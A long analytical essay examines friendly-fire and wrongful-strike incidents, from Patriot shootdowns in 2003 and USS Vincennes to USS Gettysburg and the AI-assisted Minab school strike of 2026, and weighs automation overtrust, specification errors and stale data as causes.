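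If Postol is right, the agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If three posts each have a 1 in 100 chance of a false identification and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a million. But if one radar's pulses disturb another, or all three posts rely on the same classification software, a single fault can cause all three errors. The command centre treated the matching reports as confirmation, apparently without asking whether they shared a cause.

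Riggs's sources say that the crew of a battery further back, about 100 miles to the south, then saw the other F/A-18 change on their screen from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the crew that had fired, and they waited to examine the flight data. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had fired. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire.

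This makes overtrust more plausible for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. The speed data would probably have exposed the error, and officers who looked at such data did hold fire. But the battery that launched may have had only seconds to act, and the officer who gave the order misunderstood its effect. Time pressure and a misunderstood order are different problems from believing a symbol too readily, though all three could contribute to the same launch.

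A coding bug is also possible. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's operational testing, called software the Patriot's main weakness. John Pike, who ran the defence website GlobalSecurity.org, argued that the Army had never planned for so many Patriots operating close together. Pike's explanation implies a specification error, because the designers would have left out a condition of use. Coyle's could mean either a coding bug or a specification error. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators had little chance of determining whether either error occurred. The public evidence supports interference, a misunderstood firing mode and overtrust as contributing causes, but there is not enough of it to rank them.

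### Crews trained to trust the system

The strongest evidence for overtrust is organisational. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so it recommended giving operators more control.

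The Army Research Laboratory studied the same problem at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. In 2004 a team that included Hawley read the inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley's 2007 review reports that 18 per cent of American engagements, two of eleven, were against friendly aircraft. This figure does not measure the risk to a pilot.

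The laboratory team traced the failures to what Hawley calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, without working out what the remaining tasks are, whether people can do them or how to train for them. For Patriot crews, the remaining task was to notice when the computer had misclassified something, and operational tests had already shown that it made such errors. The Army assumed that operators would make up for these errors but never tested that assumption. On this account, overtrust and specification error are closely connected, because the designers had specified a job for the crew without establishing that anyone could do it.

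An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any delay would have been intolerable in that role, and friendly aircraft were little concern. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among aircraft and ambiguous tracks, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, it told crews not to use this mode, but that caution faded after the 1991 war, in which the Army considered the weapon a great success.

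According to Hawley, the Patriot community's motto by 2003 was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British board found that trainers had taught crews much the same approach and had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The Army's board criticised the training as rote drills and considered the weapon too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

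More practice of the same kind would not have solved the problem. Vane described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens, and long periods without error encourage them to stop checking. When something goes wrong, they have to work out the whole situation before they can intervene. They also lose the skills they would have kept up by controlling the weapon themselves.

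Simulators are of limited help because the cases in which a person most needs to intervene are unusual, and trainers can't easily prepare crews for situations that nobody has foreseen. To recognise a misclassification, an operator also has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions, which takes more knowledge than following its recommendations. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, found that soldiers knew very little about the data loaded into the Patriot at start-up or how these affected the air battle. The Army made matters worse by moving operators on before they had become proficient. Hawley doubts that anyone can reasonably be expected to supervise a complex automatic weapon reliably.

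His account convincingly explains why crews were likely to overtrust the Patriot, and it agrees with laboratory research on automation bias. It is weaker as evidence about any particular crew, because Vane had asked about vigilance and trust from the beginning, and the team studied documents and watched other crews months later. The team avoided putting most of the blame on the operators, who had done what the Army taught them.

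Some crews also had reason to doubt the Patriot system, but the Army failed to pass this on to other units. Riggs, who was at a battalion headquarters in Kuwait before the invasion, saw soldiers preparing to engage an apparent missile when a contractor's employee burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The target was a Navy F/A-18. He also reported that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but units in Kuwait were never told. The Army's paper confirms that Patriot sites did not share reports of such anomalies. This failure shifts some of the responsibility from the crews to their commanders.

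### What each inquiry stressed

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusions about the Tornado shootdown, which differ in emphasis from Britain's.

| Inquiry | What it stressed | View of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| British board on the Tornado (Ministry of Defence) | Broad criteria, weak rules of engagement, training, missing communications and failed IFF | Followed the rules |
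| Central Command on the Tornado (American Forces Press Service) | Failed IFF on the aircraft | Not negligent |
| Central Command on the F/A-18 (Washington Post) | Mistaken identification at three posts | No discipline warranted |
| Army board on both shootdowns (Hawley) | Rote training and a failure to stop the F/A-18 engagement | Recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, weak links between systems and a largely automatic protocol | Trained to trust the software |
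| Army Research Laboratory (Hawley) | Undisciplined automation and the overtrust that followed | Did as trained |

The Tornado's failed IFF led to the misidentification, as Central Command said, but the failure mattered so much only because a rule treated a missing IFF reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile. The British board found fault with both the American weapon's criteria and British equipment and procedures. Its account explains more of the accident than Central Command's does, including why the jet became a target as it started to descend.

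The remaining differences partly reflect what each body had to examine. Human-factors researchers studied operators, while the Defense Science Board was asked to identify lessons from the war for the Patriot's future development. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary lists software among the shortfalls but does not specify a fault. McCarthy later applied a systems-based accident model to the Tornado shootdown in an MIT thesis.

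### Earlier warnings and later changes

The Patriot's tendency to target friendly aircraft was known well before 2003, apart from the trouble with IFF. CBS News quoted a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. CBS also reported friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation. Hawley writes that software upgrades never fully fixed the misclassification seen in tests, and that training and operating procedures did not include the warnings about it.

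After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the war did not test the restriction. The Army's lessons briefing recommended operating the Patriot manually and not having batteries work alone.

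The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that classified objects better. It did not include the new classification criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Army narrowed the rule that the Tornado had matched.

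The laboratory recommended re-examining the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that people would make the firing decisions. It also recommended developing more expert crews. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one result of the first recommendation, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby, so an order to make them ready no longer had to also serve as permission to fire.

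The Army made less progress on the second recommendation. Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but the Army did not substantially lengthen the training or adopt the new approach the team had proposed. Hawley judged that crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often in a 2006 test of upgraded software. In 2017, he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

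## Naval and air defence inquiries that blamed the crew

The Army researchers who studied the Patriot shootdowns concluded that the crews had mostly done what the Army taught them. Other inquiries have been more willing to blame human error. That term covers misreading a screen, repeating a colleague's mistake, firing too early, setting up a launcher wrongly and believing a machine the crew had reason to doubt. Only the last is overtrust, and it played little part in the best-known naval case.

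### USS Vincennes and the airliner that kept climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air defence system, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. The ship launched two missiles about seven minutes after first detecting the aircraft on radar.

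Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and wrote the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had unusually good evidence because he could compare what the crew remembered with tapes from the ship's computers, which had recorded the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of every aircraft they tracked.

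| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What one or another crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 feet and descending |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
| 20 | About 10,000 | Altitude decreasing |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 feet |

The airliner never descended, and it always answered IFF challenges in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, with the code its control tower had assigned. But the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II reply with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Mode II is a military mode, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could reply in it.

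He had read the code from a separate device, the Remote Control Indicator. When an operator selects an aircraft, the device receives replies from an area around that aircraft's position, called the gate. The gate does not follow the aircraft, so the operator has to move it by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on while the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. That morning a layer of air was carrying radio signals well beyond their normal range. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, though nobody identified which one.

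The main Aegis computers never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. A second operator challenged it again after the report and got only a Mode III reply. By then "F-14" had gone out over the ship's internal circuits, and someone had typed it as a label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

The second operator then began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a readout in front of him that showed the altitude rising. He passed on the false reports without looking at the readout, and later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

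The case does not count as overtrust because the crew believed one another over a computer whose output was correct. Training them to question the computer, as the Army later did with Patriot crews, would have given them another reason to discount the only accurate record on the ship.

Although the Mode II code came from a machine, it is weak evidence of overtrust, because the reply was probably genuine and the sailor was mistaken about which aircraft had sent it. The design made that mistake easy. The large screens had a similar weakness, since they showed each aircraft's course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended making the gate follow the selected aircraft and reconsidering whether the screens should display altitude. He also wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and Time summed up his leaked findings as blaming the men and not the machines.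 But leaving altitude off a display used to monitor climbing airliners could reasonably be called a specification error.

### Why the crew saw a dive

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what he expects. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In the previous month American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were commercial flights. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, but crews rarely had cause to challenge one.

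He also raised the simpler possibility that the operator called out only distances, which were falling, and that his listeners mistook them for altitudes. Several people remembered a figure of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height, but only 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Another explanation involves track numbers. Aegis gives every aircraft a number, and ships share these numbers over a data link. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had numbered the same aircraft 4131, and Vincennes adopted the frigate's number. That freed 4474, which was soon assigned to a US Navy jet returning to a carrier. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

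Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred because no two aircraft had held the track number 4131 at the same time. That does not establish which aircraft held 4474 or what anyone thought the number meant. His timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at 383.

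In a critical 1993 account, the U.S. Naval Institute objects that the number cannot explain the decision to shoot. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and by his own account 4474 reappeared only when the airliner was that close, which makes it less likely that 4474 prompted his announcement. But Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and made the final decision more than a minute later, so the wrong answer could still have influenced him. The published timeline does not record his question, and the mix-up is plausible but unproven. If it happened, the fault lay in a numbering rule that allowed a number to be reassigned to a second aircraft while people were still using it.

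### How much the mistakes mattered

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about this. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report of a dive "may have been pivotal" and censured the air-warfare officer for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported dive had changed the outcome, because Rogers would have treated as hostile any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored his warnings. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

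If Crowe was right, the crew's reading errors mattered little, and the fault lay in how the Navy interpreted an aircraft's failure to answer warnings. The Patriot's criteria treated a missing IFF reply in much the same way. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and that the ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. But Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar signals typical of a fighter. He was evidently still considering the evidence, and a report that the aircraft was diving would have influenced him considerably.

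None of these officers dwelt on why Rogers had so little time. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that he had spent half an hour racing towards the gunboats, and Cox confirms that the ship had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. The console operators did not decide where to take the cruiser.

The closest thing to overtrust that day happened on the Sides. Her captain, David Carlson, saw a slow, climbing aircraft with no fighter radar and judged it harmless. He was astonished to hear that the Vincennes crew intended to shoot, but he assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not, and he kept his assessment to himself. Sailors elsewhere in his control room had worked out from the IFF code that the aircraft was a commercial flight. The output of Aegis agreed with Carlson's assessment, so he was deferring to the system's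 reputation.

The first public account also contained the crew's errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists what Crowe first announced, including that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The tapes contradicted him on both points.

### USS Gettysburg and the IFF fault

Thirty-six years later, in the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, launched missiles about a minute apart at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. The first jet was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, and its crew ejected just before the missile struck. The second missile passed about 100 feet from its target, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not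 fire. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

Unlike the crew of Vincennes, Gettysburg's crew had poor information. Air Force Times, drawing on the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, reports that two systems for telling friend from foe had been failing for weeks. One was Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, which went down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the launch. The other was IFF, which had repeated faults that the strike group left largely unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that returning friendly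 aircraft quickly crowded the air picture while the crew had other contacts to watch. As the jets returned, a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced its radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft malfunctioned.

The watch in the control room changed at about the same time. The incoming operators did not know the ship's IFF had malfunctioned, according to The Washington Times (2025). They believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown.

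The chance that an unknown contact is hostile depends on how well the IFF works. In an invented case, ten friendly jets and two missiles are in the air, and the missiles never answer a challenge. If the equipment gets a reply from 98 per cent of the jets, an average of only 0.2 jets go unanswered, and an unanswered contact is a missile about nine times in ten. If faults cut the reply rate to 50 per cent, five jets go unanswered, and the same contact is a missile less than three times in ten. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will treat the contact as though the chance were still nine in ten.

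The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, which is close to a definition of overtrust. The operators did have some grounds for doubt, since the investigation found "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. But others in the ship and the strike group knew what was broken, and the operators had not been given this information, which should have lowered their trust. The most serious overtrust was in the organisation that let their watch begin without it.

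### Does the blame fit the equipment?

The investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", that he had low awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is making a mistake.

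The evidence of inadequate training is strong. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days because it was short of a refuelling ship. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's air strikes, and many of the watch did not know when the aircraft would leave or return. People outside the ship also failed to back up its crew. After the first report of an engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order anyone to stop, although a voice on the radio had called, "Stop shooting at us."

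But the summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction and the radar problems. Perhaps the investigators meant "mechanical" narrowly. With a working IFF, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly and the cruiser would not have fired. The malfunction was therefore a contributing cause, even if the captain badly misjudged what he saw.

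The Aviationist also reports that the Navy spent $55 million after the incident to correct deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. This spending doesn't prove that the deficiencies led to the shootdown, because investigations often find problems that played no part in the accident. The Navy has not said publicly whether the deficiencies were in code, specifications or hardware. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* reports that CEC, a network for sharing radar data, was also down that night and that the ship had not reported the outage. Its author believes that a working CEC would have ruled out the shootdown, but the piece is an opinion post on a blog and is weak evidence for that.

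The finding against the captain can be fair and still explain the incident poorly. He fired at contacts that several indications marked as friendly, and another captain might have waited. But a more cautious captain in the same situation would still have an unreliable IFF and a watch that nobody had briefed. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, came closer to acknowledging these problems than the summary did. When he signed off on the investigation, he wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group, including the condition of its equipment. Task & Purpose notes that the investigation considered the incident preventable and mentioned physical and psychological strain on the watch.

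It is unclear whether the captain was punished. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. Much of the section on accountability is blacked out.

### Three accidents with Phalanx guns

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It can find a target, assess the threat and fire without further orders. Three Phalanx accidents are often cited together as examples of automation out of control. The public accounts are brief, but they describe quite different failures.

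In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, USS El Paso used its Phalanx to shoot down a target drone. As the wreck fell towards the sea, the gun engaged it again, and rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding another sailor. The gun seems to have followed its rules, which still classed a falling drone as a threat. Removing such a rule would be risky, because a damaged missile can still hit a ship. A better specification would have prevented the gun from firing when a friendly ship was in the line of fire, and the exercise planners could have kept the Iwo Jima clear.

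On 25 February 1991, the day of the Scud strike at Dhahran, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff to confuse an Iraqi missile. The frigate USS Jarrett, a few miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed no one. Chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, so the gun again appears to have done what its designers specified. But somebody had also chosen automatic mode with a friendly ship nearby that was likely to use chaff. That choice is easy to defend, because an anti-ship missile was on its way.

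In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the area it could engage. The officer had not relied on incorrect output from the gun, and waiting a few more seconds would have prevented the accident.

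### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the misidentification to a set-up mistake. The unit had moved its mobile launcher and had not properly realigned it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval.

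On this account, the operator believed a false bearing and may have had no way of knowing it was false. However, a rotated bearing would not have changed the aircraft's apparent height, speed or rate of climb, which would have looked like an airliner's. He may therefore have overtrusted the system, but the clearest human errors were the missed alignment and the unauthorised launch.

Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, considered the account incomplete. Its Transportation Safety Board objected that the Iranian report described what had happened without properly explaining why, and gave too little evidence for outsiders to check. A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but criticised Iran for blaming a few low-ranking people when senior officials had kept the airspace open and were responsible for how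 the air defences were run. These objections do not rule out the misalignment as a cause. They matter because Iran was investigating its own military, traced the cause no further than the launcher, and withheld most of its evidence.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

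The system relied on satellites designed to detect the heat of rocket exhausts. Its designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites would see missiles against black space, to keep reflected sunlight out of view. That night the sun, some high clouds and a satellite lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for, and the system mistook the glare for launches. According to the usual explanation, the detection rules were incomplete, which makes this a specification error similar to the one that had caused moon echoes to be mistaken for missiles two decades before.

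Petrov could not diagnose that. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he had no confirmation from ground radars, and he knew that the system was new and did not trust it. He admitted that he had not been sure the alarm was false. Most of this comes from interviews he gave years later, and people well above him would have decided whether to retaliate, so nobody can say how close the alarm came to starting a war. The inquiry that followed found faults in the warning system, but by Petrov's account he was reprimanded for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.

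## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

The public evidence on failures of AI-assisted targeting in the 2020s is press reporting and leaks, mostly from anonymous sources. Nobody outside government has anything like the ship's computer tapes that Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories against. A person approved the action in each case, so none involved software deciding by itself whom to attack.

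The best documented case is an American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The others are a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship and Israel's reported use of a program called Lavender in Gaza.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The United States planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when military drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project's first director, Drew Cukor, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

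The system puts the data on one map. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications among the inputs. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target, and a person is supposed to check the label. When a user picks a target, the software uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

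Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude during the first strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This probably overstates Claude's role, because the figure is close to the total number of targets that American forces struck with Maven's help that day.

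Maven has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using it needed about 20 people to match the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The first day's total in Iran was more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

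A target can enter this process when a computer-vision model finds something new, such as a launcher on a road, or when planners take a fixed site from a list that analysts have built up over years. Albergotti's sources say that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and that the Minab site would have come from the list. If so, a person had labelled the site long before, and no image model needed to mistake a school for a barracks.

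### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The building was once inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had a website.

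The entry for Minab in the US military's target database was out of date. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years late with an automated replacement. According to the New York Times, one reason the entry went uncorrected is that the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and had given Iran's navy less attention.

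In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The military still had chances to catch the mistake before the war. Reviewers normally look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did. A separate, optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

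In the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes anyway. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

On 28 February 2026, the war's first day, two cruise missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, including 168 children. Iranian officials said more than 175 children and teachers were killed, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). *How Trump's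 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. The totals are fairly close, but the counts of children differ by up to 48.

The American military has published no findings. Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command then led a formal investigation and submitted his findings to Central Command in April. In May, its commander told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that it was still unreleased. President Trump has said he doubts that the missile was American.

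The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of making a civilian object the target of an attack.

### Were people or AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti reported that his sources blamed the human analysts who compile target lists. The analysts had either missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

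In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. As EconoTimes summarises it, Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. The review also blamed staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site before the strike.

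Erfan's headline overstates the findings he describes, in which overreliance on AI is one of several causes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack, and retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Both trace the error to an old record made by people. Maven can recommend a site from an old list, in which case the software repeats a human mistake. The accounts differ over what happened next. Albergotti mainly describes what reviewers would normally have done, while Bloomberg's sources helped examine what the staff did in this case. Bloomberg's account is therefore better evidence on overtrust, although it depends on anonymous sources, and officials under criticism may find it convenient to blame software.

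Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company still changed Maven after the strike. According to Erfan, the new functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify the target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November, Palantir was promoting its attention to civilian protection.

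The school might not have survived even without Maven. Outdated records misled planners long before AI was used to produce target lists. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and the director of the CIA later told Congress that the military's databases had not recorded the embassy's move to its new site. But there is little evidence so far that AI makes such mistakes less likely. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

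### Is stale data a fourth cause?

No account of Minab describes a coding bug. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their programmers intended. A bug remains possible, for example if Maven was supposed to show the database's warnings but didn't. However, Cohen reports that commanders bypassed the warnings, which suggests that the commanders knew about them.

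The second question, whether a correct specification would have prevented the harm, is harder because the record was probably right when somebody wrote it. The building had been part of a military base, and nobody updated the record after that changed. The outdated record looks like a separate cause from the program and its specification.

Records of buildings go out of date, so a system that picks targets from them needs a rule for handling old records. If nobody required Maven to check the age of a record, that is a specification error. Palantir's defence that finding deficiencies in the intelligence was not the software's job supports this reading. If that is true, the software met its specification, but the specification left out a check that the staff were relying on.

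The need for such a requirement was foreseeable. GAO had criticised the target database in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. The changes to Maven also show that Palantir could build such a check within months.

The requirement would have to be based on when somebody last confirmed what a building was used for, rather than on a simple age limit for images. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that the planners' images of Minab were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the entrances and the play area were all there by 2017, so if both dates are right, the images should already have shown a school. A rule that rejected images more than ten years old would have allowed this target. A rule based on the date of the last review might have allowed it too, since analysts had reviewed the building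 several times without correcting its label.

Stale data is therefore best recorded as bad input, a separate contributing cause, and the failure to guard against it as a specification error. Correcting the entry for Minab would have protected one school, but a rule against striking any site whose use nobody had recently confirmed would have covered every old entry in the database.

The answer to the third question depends on the person. A reviewer who saw only the old label and no image comparison had little reason to object. Staff who expected Maven to catch old data made what psychologists would call an error of omission, which was overtrust if Bloomberg's sources are right.

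In Cohen's account, a database correctly flagged the intelligence as old, and the commanders went ahead anyway. This is closer to the officer on the Vincennes who ignored an accurate altitude reading than to a Patriot crew that believed a false symbol. The commanders chose to accept a risk, and training them to be more sceptical of software would not have prevented that.

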